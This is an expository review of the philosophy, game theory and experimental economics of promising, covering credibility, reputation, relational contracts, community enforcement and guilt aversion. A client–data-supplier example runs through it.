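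Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, also defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity, but argues that his theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. Scanlon himself discusses the case of the "profligate pal", a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If a promise binds only when someone expects it to be kept, this friend has no duty to keep his next promise, and a long enough record of broken promises would free him from blame for breaking more. Encarnacion proposes a modified theory meant to avoid this result.

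### Claims that the promiser gives directly

Normative-power theorists avoid the circle by holding that the duty does not depend on expectations, because a promiser can directly give the promisee a claim to performance. H. L. A. Hart described the promisee as gaining temporary authority to decide how the promiser shall act in one specific matter. On this view, the profligate pal owes what he promised even though nobody expects to get it.

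These theorists have to answer Hume's complaint that such a power would be magic. Joseph Raz answers that people have it because it is valuable. By committing themselves to others, they can cooperate and form relationships that would otherwise be out of reach. Shiffrin defends the power to promise by comparing it to the power to consent. A homeowner who says "come in" changes what a visitor may do, and few people find that mysterious. The comparison weakens Hume's complaint, although he could reply that consent also depends on convention.

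This theory gives the clearest account of what the client is owed, but little basis for predicting what will happen. On David Owens's account, someone whose colleague has promised a lift home gains the right to require the lift. Owens thinks people want that authority for its own sake, apart from any interest in knowing whether the lift will come. The client can likewise have a valid claim to the dataset and no reason to expect it. The claim is evidence that the dataset will arrive only if the supplier tends to do what it owes. Van Roojen acknowledges that Scanlon's account needs a similar assumption, that people meet their obligations often enough.

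### Invitations to trust

Another group of philosophers begins with the promiser's character. *Promises and Trust* (Friedrich and Southwood, 2011) gives the example of Albert, who has been unfaithful to his wife Berta and promises to be faithful from now on. By promising, he invites her to trust him. If she accepts, or at least does not refuse, he is obligated not to betray the trust he invited.

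For Friedrich and Southwood, trusting someone takes more than expecting him to act as he said he would. If Berta expects Albert to be faithful only because their society punishes infidelity with death, she does not trust him in this sense. She has to believe that he will be moved by something like concern for her or for their marriage. Friedrich and Southwood also deny that raising an expectation is enough to create a promissory obligation. A drinker who sincerely tells his barman that he would turn down a job in another town may assure the barman that he is staying without inviting the barman to trust him to stay.

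Friedrich and Southwood, unlike Hume, say that promising cannot solve the problem Hume's farmers face if both openly care only about their own interests. Hume thinks it can, because the penalty for breaking a promise makes it in each farmer's interest to help. Part of this disagreement is about the word "trust", since a farmer may confidently rely on a neighbour who is afraid of working alone next year. An observer estimating the chance that the neighbour will help with the harvest may find that fear as useful as good character, provided it lasts until the help is due.

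Friedrich and Southwood think a promise would be impossible in the worst kind of Hobbesian state of nature, because nobody can genuinely invite trust knowing that there is no chance of getting it. They compare this to sending a wedding invitation to a great-great-grandmother who cannot leave her hospital bed. The circle can therefore start only where people already have some faith in each other.

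A supplier's delivery record gives the client a reason to plan on delivery before the supplier promises anything. In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman argues that a promise offers an additional reason, which the client gains by trusting the supplier. He thinks the client can trust the supplier without positive evidence that it is reliable, as long as the client watches for signs of unreliability and would stop trusting if it saw any.

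However, the additional reason exists only if the supplier is trustworthy. A dishonest supplier can make the same offer, and a client that accepts it will only seem to have gained a reason. The client's only protection is to watch for warning signs, and it may not have seen enough of a new supplier to notice any.

Hinchman also distinguishes disappointing trust from betraying it. If the supplier finds a virus in the dataset on the due date and withholds the dataset, it disappoints the client's trust but arguably does not betray it. If the supplier delivers only because somebody forces it to, it betrays the client's trust without disappointing it. Someone who wants to predict the supplier's next delivery should not treat the first case as an ordinary failure or the second as an ordinary success.

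### When talk changes what a listener expects

Game theorists set aside duty and ask when a rational listener should believe what it hears. Cheap talk changes no payoffs by itself, but Farrell and Rabin (1996) note in *Cheap Talk* that listeners respond to it, and their response can matter a great deal to the speaker. A sensible listener therefore asks why the speaker would want to be believed.

Two tests help determine whether an unenforced promise gives the listener a reason to rely on it. A message is self-committing if the speaker's best choice, once the listener believes it, is to do what it says. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

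For example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together and are leaving work in separate cars. The town has three equally good restaurants and a worse one by the station. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet at the same good restaurant, 1 if they meet at the station, and nothing if they miss each other. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." The message is self-committing because if Roberto believes her, he will go there, and she will want to go there too. It is also self-signalling because if she were really going to Eatery 1, she would not want him waiting at Eatery 2. Roberto can therefore safely believe her, even though she has promised nothing and would face no penalty for lying.

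Roberto could also treat her words as noise. If listeners ignore everything speakers say, speakers have no reason to choose their words with care, so listeners are right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd when two people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. People start from the usual meaning of the words and then consider whether the speaker has a motive to lie. A shared language gives Roberto a reason to settle on one of two consistent sets of expectations, as the practice of promising does for Kolodny and Wallace's promisee.

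The supplier's promise is not self-committing, because once the client has paid, the supplier does better by not delivering. It is not self-signalling either, because a supplier that plans to cheat also wants the client to believe the promise. If the supplier cares only about this one payment, the promise gives the client no additional reason to expect delivery.

A penalty for non-delivery can change this, but the amount matters:

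| Penalty | Supplier's gain if it delivers | Supplier's gain if it takes the 40 and does not deliver | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 40 | No | No |
| 30 | 15 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 50 | 15 | −10 | Yes | Yes |

A penalty of 30 is enough to make an ordinary supplier deliver. But suppose the client might instead be dealing with a supplier whose cost would be 60. That supplier would lose 20 by delivering but keep 10 by taking the payment of 40 and paying the penalty, so it makes the same promise as an ordinary supplier. With a penalty of 50, it would lose money either way and has no reason to promise. The client can then learn from the promise, because a supplier that did not expect to deliver would not have made it.

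The penalty could be a fine, the future business that the supplier would lose, as in Hume's account, or the supplier's own discomfort at breaking its word. The philosophers' reasons can enter the calculation here, because a duty makes the promise more credible to the extent that the supplier would mind violating it.

Game theorists disagree about whether a message needs to pass both tests. In Robert Aumann's example, Artemis and Calliope each choose whether to hunt stag or rabbits. If both hunt stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Artemis says that she will hunt stag. If Calliope believes her and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and 8 by switching to rabbits, so the message is self-committing. But even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets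 8 instead of 7. Aumann concluded that Calliope can learn nothing from the message about what Artemis will do. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that this argument has merit but suspect that talking would still help.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, Charness tested Aumann's conjecture with only one player sending messages. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, cite his work as support for the view that a self-committing message is credible enough. But Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found that agreements are fragile when each player always prefers the other to make a particular choice.

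Baliga and Morris also show that the self-signalling test matters much more when the listener is unsure whom it is dealing with. In their example, two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs a firm 90 and returns 100 only if both firms invest. There is a one-in-five chance that the first firm's cost is 110, in which case it will not invest. If the second firm invests without knowing the first firm's cost, it can expect at best 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so it stays out.

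Now suppose the first firm announces its cost before the two firms decide whether to invest. If each firm's investment does a small harm of 1 to the other, a high-cost firm has no reason to claim a low cost, because the second firm would then invest and harm it. The second firm can therefore believe the announcement, and both invest when the cost is low, gaining 9 each. If each firm's investment instead brings the other a benefit of 1, investing together is worth 11 each. But a high-cost firm would then claim a low cost to get that benefit, so the second firm learns nothing from the announcement and neither firm invests.

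A vague statement may be informative when the speaker has only a limited reason to exaggerate. Farrell and Rabin describe a model, based on work by Crawford and Sobel, in which a worker wants her employer to think she is slightly abler than she is, but not so able that she gets a job she cannot handle. The employer cannot trust an exact claim, because she would always exaggerate a little. The employer can believe a broad claim if claiming the next category up would overstate her ability more than she wants. For the same reason, a client might doubt a supplier that says it needs exactly nine days but believe one that says "weeks, not months", if a supplier that needed months would not want an order due in weeks.

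## When future dealings make a promise worth keeping

A supplier that hopes for more orders has a reason to deliver that it would not have in a one-time deal. If it takes the client's 40 and sends nothing, it gains 25 more than by delivering, but it may lose the profit on every later order. Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends mainly on how much the supplier values later orders and on who finds out about the breach.

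### The basic condition

Suppose the client orders the same dataset every month and will stop ordering for good after one breach. The supplier earns 15 on each order it fills. It values later orders less than the present one because it would rather have money sooner and because the client may disappear for unrelated reasons. The discount factor *d* combines both effects. If the supplier would accept 95 today in place of 100 next month, and the client has a 10 percent chance of going out of business in the meantime, *d* is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

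In present terms, a supplier that always delivers earns

15 + 15*d* + 15*d*² + … = 15 / (1 − *d*)

A supplier that cheats earns 40 now and nothing afterwards. Keeping the promise therefore pays when 15/(1 − *d*) is at least 40, or equivalently when *d* is at least 0.625.

In the general form of the condition, given by Wolitzky (2022) in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, the gain from a breach can be at most *d*/(1 − *d*) times what the player loses in each later round once cooperation ends. The supplier would gain 25 from a breach and lose 15 in each later round. When *d* is 0.625, *d*/(1 − *d*) is 5/3, so the supplier's future orders are worth exactly 25 to it, the same as the gain from a breach.

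Meeting the condition makes delivery possible but does not guarantee it. If clients expect the supplier to cheat in every round, they never pay, and a supplier that expects no further orders has no reason to deliver even if one client does pay. This outcome is stable however patient the supplier is. The folk theorem in game theory is, roughly, that patient players who can see each other's actions can sustain almost any outcome that leaves each of them better off than it could ensure on its own. An observer who knows *d* can therefore tell whether the supplier would gain by cheating on a client that would otherwise keep ordering, but not whether the two have settled into trading.

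The client also has to remember the breach. Schlegel and Sun consider software agents that can prove they have deleted information, and note that an agent that forgets past offers cannot make threats that depend on those offers. They see this as an advantage in bargaining, where such threats can cause long delays. But forgetting would seriously handicap a client that pays in advance.

Now suppose the supplier sells to a different client each month, and future clients learn of a breach only with probability *q*. If they do not learn of it, they keep ordering. The condition becomes

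*d* × *q* × 15 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 25

| Chance that future clients learn of a breach | Lowest discount factor at which delivering pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.994 |

The condition is the same whether the supplier plans to cheat once or to keep cheating until somebody notices. In the last row, a supplier that discounts the future only because it might go out of business would have to expect well over a hundred more rounds of trade for keeping its promise to be worthwhile.

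### Unusually large deals

These figures assume every deal is the same size. At *d* = 0.9, the orders the supplier would lose after a known breach are worth 0.9 × 15 / 0.1 = 135. Cheating on an ordinary order gains it only 25, so it delivers. But if a client places an order *k* times the usual size, and the price and cost grow in proportion, cheating gains 25*k*. If *k* is above 5.4, the supplier does better by cheating, even if it has filled a hundred ordinary orders. If only half of all breaches are discovered, the limit falls to 2.7.

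A client that needs ten times the usual amount can split the order in two and pay for the second half only after the first has arrived. The supplier would gain 125 by cheating on either half, which is less than the 135 it would lose.

The supplier can also cheat many clients at the same time. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, note that a firm that passes off poor goods as good ones will also sell more of them, because they cost less to make. Suppose the supplier can fill ten orders a month. At *d* = 0.9, honest trade is worth 10 × 15 / 0.1 = 1,500 to it. Taking money without doing the work requires no capacity, so the supplier could collect 40 from each of 38 clients in one month and leave with 1,520. A sudden push for advance payments is therefore a bad sign, even from a supplier with a good record.

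A change in the supplier's own circumstances can have the same effect. If it gets into financial trouble and its discount factor drops to 0.5, its future orders are worth only 15, and it gains by cheating even on an ordinary order. The buyer cannot predict this from the supplier's record.

### Prices and payment terms that make honesty pay

Klein and Leffler study a market in which no court enforces promises about quality and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers cannot tell before they buy whether a product is better than the minimum quality. If a firm cheats one buyer, every other buyer knows by the next period, nobody forgets, and the firm cannot return to the industry under a new name. Even under these favourable assumptions, firms cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, because they would make no profit on the future sales they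 forfeit.

The price therefore has to include a premium. If the supplier charges *P* for a dataset that costs it 25 to produce, it earns (*P* − 25)/(1 − *d*) by always delivering and *P* by cheating. Delivering pays only if *P* is at least 25/*d*. At *d* = 0.9 this is about 27.80, so a client that bargains the price down to 26 removes the supplier's reason to deliver. If only half of all breaches are detected, the lowest safe price rises to about 30.60. Klein and Leffler likewise expect a larger premium when buyers communicate badly or forget. They credit the basic idea to Adam Smith, who explained that goldsmiths and jewellers earned high wages because they were entrusted with precious metals.

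A premium should attract new firms, but Klein and Leffler argue that competition doesn't remove it because firms compete for these customers by spending on things that would lose their value if the firm closed, such as advertising its name. The premium then gives the firm an ordinary return on that spending, and a firm that cheats loses what it spent. Buyers can treat expensive advertising as evidence that a firm has something to lose, even if the advertisements contain no information about the product.

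Two firms that deal with each other regularly can use the same incentive without many other buyers. Klein and Leffler cite 1963 research by Stewart Macaulay, who found that businesses very rarely relied on formal contracts or legal threats with one another. Economists call these informal agreements relational contracts, and Wolitzky counts a 2003 paper by Jonathan Levin among the main studies of them. Such an agreement enforces itself if each side, whenever its turn comes, prefers keeping the relationship to taking an immediate gain and ending it.

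The amount that either side can credibly promise is limited by what it would lose if the relationship ended. In the running example the client would lose 60 a round and the supplier only 15, so it makes a large difference who has to trust whom:

| Payment terms | Supplier's gain from cheating | Client's gain from cheating | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in advance | 25 | None | 0.625 |
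| 40 after delivery | None | 40 | 0.4 |
| 20 in advance and 20 after delivery | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |

Payment after delivery works better than payment in advance because the party tempted to cheat is then the client, which has more to lose. Splitting the payment works even better, because each side can then gain by cheating only a third of what it would lose in every later round, so both will cooperate even if they discount the future heavily.

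Outsiders do not have to know that a relational contract exists. Each party only needs to be able to tell whether the other has performed, so they can agree on things that would be hard to prove to a judge. Klein and Leffler's example is the taste of a hamburger. But the parties must agree on whether each has performed. If the client honestly believes that the data are bad and withholds the second 20, a supplier that believes the data are good will conclude that the client has cheated.

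### When both sides know which round is the last

Suppose the client and the supplier agree on ten orders, after which the supplier will close. In the tenth round the supplier has no future orders to lose, so it will cheat, and the client won't pay. In the ninth round the supplier knows it won't be paid in the tenth whatever it does, so again it has nothing to lose. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the client doesn't pay even in the first.

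The conclusion depends on both sides knowing which round is last. If each round has a 90 percent chance of leading to another, the relationship will eventually end, but the supplier always has future orders to lose. The discount factor already allows for this uncertainty. If the supplier knows it will close in December and the client does not, trade continues until December, when the client loses 40.

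The economist Reinhard Selten applied the same argument to a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of its towns, one after another. The store could cut prices to punish the first competitor, hoping to frighten off the rest. But punishment loses money, and the store would gain nothing by punishing the last competitor. Selten worked backwards from there and concluded that the store never punishes anyone.

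Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out an odd implication of this argument, which is that even if the store has punished every competitor so far, the next one should still expect it to give in. They trace this to an assumption of common knowledge, meaning that all the firms know what the store gains from each action, know that the others know it, and so on without limit. Once the competitors have even a slight doubt about the store, they can use its past actions to help predict its future ones.

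### Reputation as a belief about types

In the second theory of reputation, observers are unsure what type of agent they face. Milgrom and Roberts define a player's reputation as what other players believe about its unknown characteristics, and assume they use these beliefs to predict its behaviour. This definition is broader than one that treats reputation as an assessment passed between agents, because it includes beliefs a client forms from its own dealings alone.

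In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) suppose that Selten's competitors see a small chance that the store is a "strong" type that benefits from a fight. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early competitors, because giving in would prove that it is ordinary and encourage all the others to enter. In one of their examples, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is strong is enough to keep competitors away as long as more than ten towns remain.

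The same reasoning works for honesty. Suppose the supplier will receive at most two orders, and everyone can see what happens to the first. The supplier is either honest and always delivers, or selfish and cares only about its own payoff. The client gains 60 if the dataset arrives and loses 40 if it does not, so it pays when it thinks the chance of delivery is at least 0.4. For simplicity, the supplier does not discount the second order.

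If clients think there is a 50 percent chance that the supplier is honest, a selfish supplier that cheats on the first order gets 40 and no second order. If it delivers the first order and cheats on the second, it gets 15 + 40 = 55, so it imitates an honest supplier at first. Clients learn nothing from the first delivery, because both types deliver, but a 50 percent chance of honesty is still enough for them to pay again.

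Suppose the chance that the supplier is honest is only 20 percent. If a selfish supplier always delivered the first order, a delivery would leave that chance at 20 percent and clients would refuse to pay for the second order, so the selfish supplier would gain nothing by delivering. If a selfish supplier never delivered the first order, a delivery would prove honesty, so a selfish supplier would want to deliver too. In equilibrium it delivers the first order with probability 0.375. That order then has a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5 chance of arriving, so the client pays. After a delivery, the chance that the supplier is honest rises to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which is just enough to make paying again worthwhile. If the client then pays with probability 0.625, the selfish supplier expects 15 + 0.625 × 40 = 40 from delivering first, the same as from cheating at once.

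With two orders to come, clients will therefore pay as long as the chance of honesty is at least 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Every additional order multiplies the figure by 0.4 again:

| Orders still to come | Lowest chance of honesty at which the client pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.41% |
| 8 | 0.066% |

A client that thinks one supplier in a thousand is honest will pay if at least eight orders remain. If nine or more remain, even a selfish supplier is certain to deliver. These figures assume that observers treat one failure to deliver as proof that the supplier is selfish and never change their minds afterwards. Kreps and Wilson make the equivalent assumption about their store.

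A promise that a supplier kept when it could have gained by breaking it is much stronger evidence of honesty than many promises that it had every reason to keep. Suppose a client and a supplier plan a hundred orders and the first ninety arrive. The client still has good reason to pay for the next one, but the chance that the supplier is honest remains one in a thousand, because a selfish supplier would also have delivered all ninety. The client starts to learn about the supplier's character only near the end, when a selfish supplier would sometimes cheat.

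Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that even less doubt can be enough. Even if every competitor knows that the store is ordinary, the store may still fight to protect its reputation, as long as each competitor is unsure whether the others know.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove a more general result about a long-lived player that meets a series of short-lived ones. Suppose the short-lived players think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player will always act in the way it would most like to commit to. If it is patient enough, the long-lived player then earns nearly as much in every equilibrium as it would if it could commit. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this is because the short-lived players eventually come to expect what the long-lived player always does,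 and respond accordingly. The result rules out outcomes that are bad for the patient player, which the folk theorem allows along with good ones.

Levine and Fudenberg add that the result needs modifying when players move in turn, because observers may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. A new supplier that wants payment in advance faces this problem. Until someone pays, an honest supplier looks the same as a dishonest one, and it may never get the chance to prove its honesty. It can get round this by sending a free sample or accepting a small trial order.

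### Why such reputations fade

Clients can often see the result of a supplier's work but not what the supplier did. A file may arrive corrupted because the supplier skipped its checks or because the network failed. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that in these conditions a player cannot forever maintain a reputation for behaviour that goes against its immediate interest, because observers eventually learn whether it is committed to that behaviour.

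Suppose that 5 percent of a careful supplier's files arrive corrupted, compared with 30 percent of a careless supplier's, and that clients are 99 percent sure that this supplier is careful. One corrupted file lowers their confidence only to 94 percent, so a selfish supplier can skip its checks today with little harm to its reputation. But it will face the same temptation tomorrow, and if it skips them every time, about 30 percent of its files will arrive corrupted, too many for clients to blame on the network.

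A selfish supplier can't keep its reputation forever by resolving never to skip a check. If clients were certain that even a selfish supplier always checked its files, they would blame every corrupted file on bad luck, and their opinion of the supplier would not change. Cripps and colleagues use a simple version of their model, in which both sides' behavior depends only on this opinion, to show that the supplier would then have no reason to check. It must therefore be careless some of the time, and clients gradually learn from its results that it is selfish. When clients can see exactly what the supplier does, a single lapse reveals this, and the fear of being found out can preserve its reputation indefinitely.

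This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's result, which concerns what a very patient player can expect to earn when it starts out. A reputation can be profitable for a long time and still run out, and trade can continue after it does. In an example from Cripps and colleagues, a firm earns 2 a period if it works hard and customers trust it, and 1 if it is lazy and they do not. If the public evidence matches the firm's effort 90 percent of the time, a patient firm that everybody knows to be selfish can still average up to 1.875. Customers respond to bad results by trusting the firm less, so they can rely on its wish for future orders even though they know it is selfish.

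Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations last only if something keeps creating new doubt. If a company's character can change, for instance when new managers take over, clients never become completely sure whether it is good or bad, so the company's recent conduct continues to affect what they expect.

### Punishment by a whole community

If a supplier deals with each client only once, a cheated client has no future orders to withhold, so other clients must punish the supplier. Wolitzky notes that if everyone sees everything, the basic condition for a promise to be worth keeping is the same for a thousand members as for two, but in large groups hardly anyone sees everything.

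Observers need information about each member of a group separately, because publishing a summary does not help much. If a marketplace with a thousand suppliers announces only the overall share of orders that arrived, one supplier's failure to deliver changes the figure by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from the effect of ordinary accidents. Wolitzky surveys several proofs that a fixed amount of public information gives individuals almost no reason to cooperate once a group is large enough relative to their patience.

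Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, found that a community can sometimes cooperate even when each member knows only what has happened to him. Wolitzky describes how this works when people meet in random pairs and cannot recognise one another. Each person cooperates until someone cheats him, then cheats everyone he meets. The number of people cheating roughly doubles each round at first, so in a community of a thousand it takes about ten rounds for cheating to become widespread and reach the person who started it. Someone who cares enough about what happens ten rounds from now will therefore not cheat first.

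This threat would not work well in the supplier's market. It requires a client that has lost 40 to an unknown supplier to refuse to pay from then on. But if nearly all the other suppliers are still honest, the client would give up a gain of 60 each time it refused. Theorists have found elaborate strategies that avoid this problem, with a long opening phase in which nobody reacts to cheating, but real clients seem unlikely to follow them.

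A few members who always cheat do even more damage. Wolitzky reports results that he and Takuo Sugaya proved for groups in which each member has a small, fixed chance of being such a person. If members cannot recognise one another, cooperation collapses once the group is large enough, however patient the others are. In a community of a thousand where 1 percent always cheat, about ten people are already spreading cheating through the group, so one more makes little difference and an ordinary member has little to lose by cheating too. If members can recognise one another, each pair can base its cooperation on its own past dealings and ignore everyone else's, but this works only for pairs that meet often.

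Sugaya and Wolitzky find that gossip makes cooperation possible again under fairly mild conditions, provided partners tell each other what they know about everyone else before they deal. News of a breach then spreads about as fast as the cheating did in Kandori's model, but people punish only the person responsible. Kandori also obtained a much stronger result for communities in which members carry labels that others can see. In both cases, observers need to know whom they are dealing with and how that person stands with the community, but they don't need to have seen the breach themselves.

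In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention the well-known historical cases of the medieval Maghribi traders, who relied on agents overseas, and the ranchers and landowners of Shasta County, California. Wolitzky describes a more exact test by Karlan and colleagues, who surveyed several hundred residents of two shantytowns in Lima. In their theory, a borrower who defaults loses the friendships that connect him to the lender, so the most he can credibly promise to repay depends on what those friendships are worth. If a borrower's friendship with a go-between is worth 50 and the go-between's friendship with the lender is worth 30, the connection can support a loan of at most 30. The survey supported the predictions that the weakest friendship in a chain largely determines how useful the chain is for borrowing, and that indirect connections matter roughly as much as direct ones.

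Communities punish some breaches more than others. In rural western Kenya, Miguel and Gugerty found that school committees in ethnically mixed areas put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees, and that schools there had less money. In Kampala, Habyarimana and colleagues tested two explanations for such differences with an experiment in which people decided how much money to give to someone else. People were substantially more generous to members of their own ethnic group than to others, but only when the recipient could see who the giver was. This suggests that they expected their own group to hold them to account.

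## Why people keep promises when their reputation is not at stake

Hume expected a learned sense of duty to make many people keep their word even when no one could hold them to account. If he was right, even a promise between strangers who will never meet again can be worth something. Economists have tested whether people keep such promises by paying strangers to play games in which one player can make a promise and then profit from breaking it, with no later penalty.

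### A promise to a stranger

In *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006), students in a California classroom played a single game in pairs, without knowing who their partner was. Player A chooses whether to go in or stay out. If A stays out, both get $5. If A goes in, player B chooses whether to roll a die. If B doesn't roll, B gets $14 and A gets nothing. If B rolls, B gets $10 and A gets $12, unless the die comes up 1, in which case A gets nothing. Rolling costs B $4 and gives A $10 on average.

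The die also prevents an A who ends up with nothing from knowing whether B refused to roll or the roll was unlucky. The experimenters rolled a die for every B, so the other students couldn't tell who had refused. A selfish B never rolls, and an A who expects this stays out, just as the client refuses to pay in the supplier's one-time deal.

In some sessions, each B could first write A a message in their own words. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran sessions in which staying out paid each player $7, which made going in less attractive.

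| Sessions | A goes in | B rolls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for staying out, no messages | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 for staying out, messages from B | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $7 for staying out, no messages | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 for staying out, messages from B | 47% | 49% | 31% |

When A wrote to B instead, the messages had no significant effect.

Of the Bs whose message contained a promise or another statement of intent, 79% rolled, compared with 33% of the Bs who could have promised and didn't. Some of this gap may exist because people who already mean to roll are more likely to say so. But if that were the whole explanation, allowing messages would not have changed the overall share of Bs who rolled, and that share rose by more than 20 percentage points at both payoff levels.

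The players may still have cared what the experimenters thought of them. Researchers can remove this motive with a double-blind procedure, in which even the experimenters cannot tell who made which choice. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that results under such a procedure were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. However, Deck, Servátka and Tucker (2013), in *An examination of the effect of messages on cooperation*, found no evidence that messages increased cooperation under either a double-blind or an ordinary procedure. Their result therefore raises doubts about how dependable the basic effect is, but doesn't suggest that people keep promises to impress experimenters. Most of the evidence still supports the effect. Ederer and Schneider (2020), in *Trust and Promises over Time*, list several other experiments in which messages such as promises considerably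 increased trust and cooperation.

### Guilt at letting someone down

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion. In their model, B feels guilty to the extent that A gets less than B thinks A expected. Let *τ* be B's estimate of how likely A thinks it is that B will roll. A then expects 10*τ* on average and gets 0 if B doesn't roll. If *γ* measures how sensitive B is to guilt, B rolls when

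14 − *γ* × 10*τ* < 10, or equivalently when *γτ* > 0.4

If B's *γ* is 0.5, B rolls only when *τ* is above 0.8. If a promise raises *τ* from 0.6 to 0.9, B will keep it. The promise works by changing what B thinks A expects, much as in Scanlon's account of why promises bind.

To test this, Charness and Dufwenberg paid players for accurate guesses about one another's beliefs. In the $5 sessions with messages from B, Bs who rolled guessed on average that the As expected 73% of Bs to roll, while Bs who didn't roll guessed 45%. The same pattern appeared in every version of the game. It does not prove that expectations caused Bs to roll, because people who plan to roll may assume that others expect it of them. *Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2010) raised this objection and reported three experiments without promises, in which recipients' expectations did not matter.

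Promises also changed these guesses much less than they changed behaviour. Bs who had promised guessed 63% and those who hadn't guessed 55%, while their rates of rolling were 79% and 33%. The comparison is rough because the question was about As in general, not the particular A who had received the promise.

A simpler explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. Charness and Dufwenberg considered a version in which every lie causes the liar a fixed amount of distress, but doubted it, partly because poker players bluff without remorse.

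Which explanation is right matters in practice because they predict different behavior when the stakes rise. If every payoff in the game were 100 times larger, guilt in the model would grow by the same factor as the temptation, so B would roll under the same condition as before. But if breaking a promise feels as bad as losing a fixed $6, B would keep the promise when breaking it gains $4 and break it when the gain is $400.

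### Switching partners after the promise

In the California experiment, B's promise also gave A a reason to expect a roll, so the effects of the promise and the expectation were hard to separate. *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated them in an experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany. Two players exchanged short messages before learning which of them would be the "dictator", who then faced the same choice as B, with payoffs in euros. Most players promised each other that they would roll.

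Vanberg then gave half of the dictators a new recipient from another pair. These dictators knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier conversation. The recipients didn't know whether they were among those switched, so a recipient who had received a promise expected the same either way. These are the results for dictators who had promised to roll:

| Recipient the dictator now faces | Dictators who rolled | Dictators' average estimate of the recipient's confidence in a roll (0 to 1) |
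|---|---|---|
| The person the dictator promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| A new person who received a promise from someone else | 54% | 0.76 |
| A new person who received no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

Dictators treated the first two groups differently, although they thought both had nearly the same expectations. They treated the last two groups alike, although they thought one expected more. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their own word. This fits the philosophical view that a promise gives a claim only to the promisee.

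Making a promise was also weak evidence of a dictator's general character. After a switch, dictators who had promised were no more likely to roll than dictators who had not, 54% to 56% of whom rolled. A client who overhears a supplier promise something to someone else may therefore learn little about how the supplier would treat the client.

### Changing expectations directly

The dictators Vanberg switched to new recipients had not created those recipients' expectations, so they may not have felt responsible for them. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, changed expectations while keeping each pair together. In their experiment with 280 students in Los Angeles, a dictator could write to a recipient, who then decided whether to play. Both then learned whether the dictator had a 5 in 6 or a 1 in 6 chance of being able to give anything. A dictator who turned out to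 be able to give therefore faced a recipient with good reason to expect either a lot or very little, although the promise was the same.

Dictators who had promised gave an average of $7.08 of a possible $12 when the recipient had reason to expect more, and $6.48 when the recipient had reason to expect less. Dictators who had not promised showed no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer call this conditional guilt aversion, meaning that people mind disappointing an expectation if their own promise supports it. This would explain why Vanberg's dictators ignored expectations that somebody else had raised.

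The effect is real but small, at 60 cents. Dictators who promised gave $2.16 more than those who didn't, but that larger gap partly reflects differences in who chose to promise. Each dictator also had to say what they would do in both situations, which may have encouraged some to give different answers for each. Ederer and Stremitzer note that other researchers got similar results when each participant faced only one situation.

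*Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in Rome that varied both promises and expectations. It used Vanberg's game, but players were told after the conversation that the chance of switching partners was either 25% or 75%. Recipients who had received a promise were more confident when a switch was unlikely, and dictators knew they were. Yet among dictators who stayed with the person they had promised, 51% rolled when expectations were high and 58% when they were low. If guilt at disappointing the recipient were the main motive, dictators should have rolled more often when expectations were high.

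The evidence for a preference for keeping one's word was also mixed. When switches were likely, 58% of dictators kept their own promise, but only 28% of switched promisers rolled for someone who had received a promise from another player. When switches were unlikely, the figures were 51% and 47%, not a significant difference. Switched promisers also responded to expectations, rolling significantly more often when switches were unlikely (47%) than when they were likely (28%). Di Bartolomeo and colleagues conclude that the value people place on keeping their own promises does not depend on expectations, but their data support this in only one of the two conditions.

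### One-sided promises and agreements

The results may differ partly because these experiments studied different kinds of promise. In Vanberg's game, either player might become the dictator and the two could write back and forth, so many players in effect agreed that each would roll if chosen. In the California game, only B could promise, and A couldn't reply.

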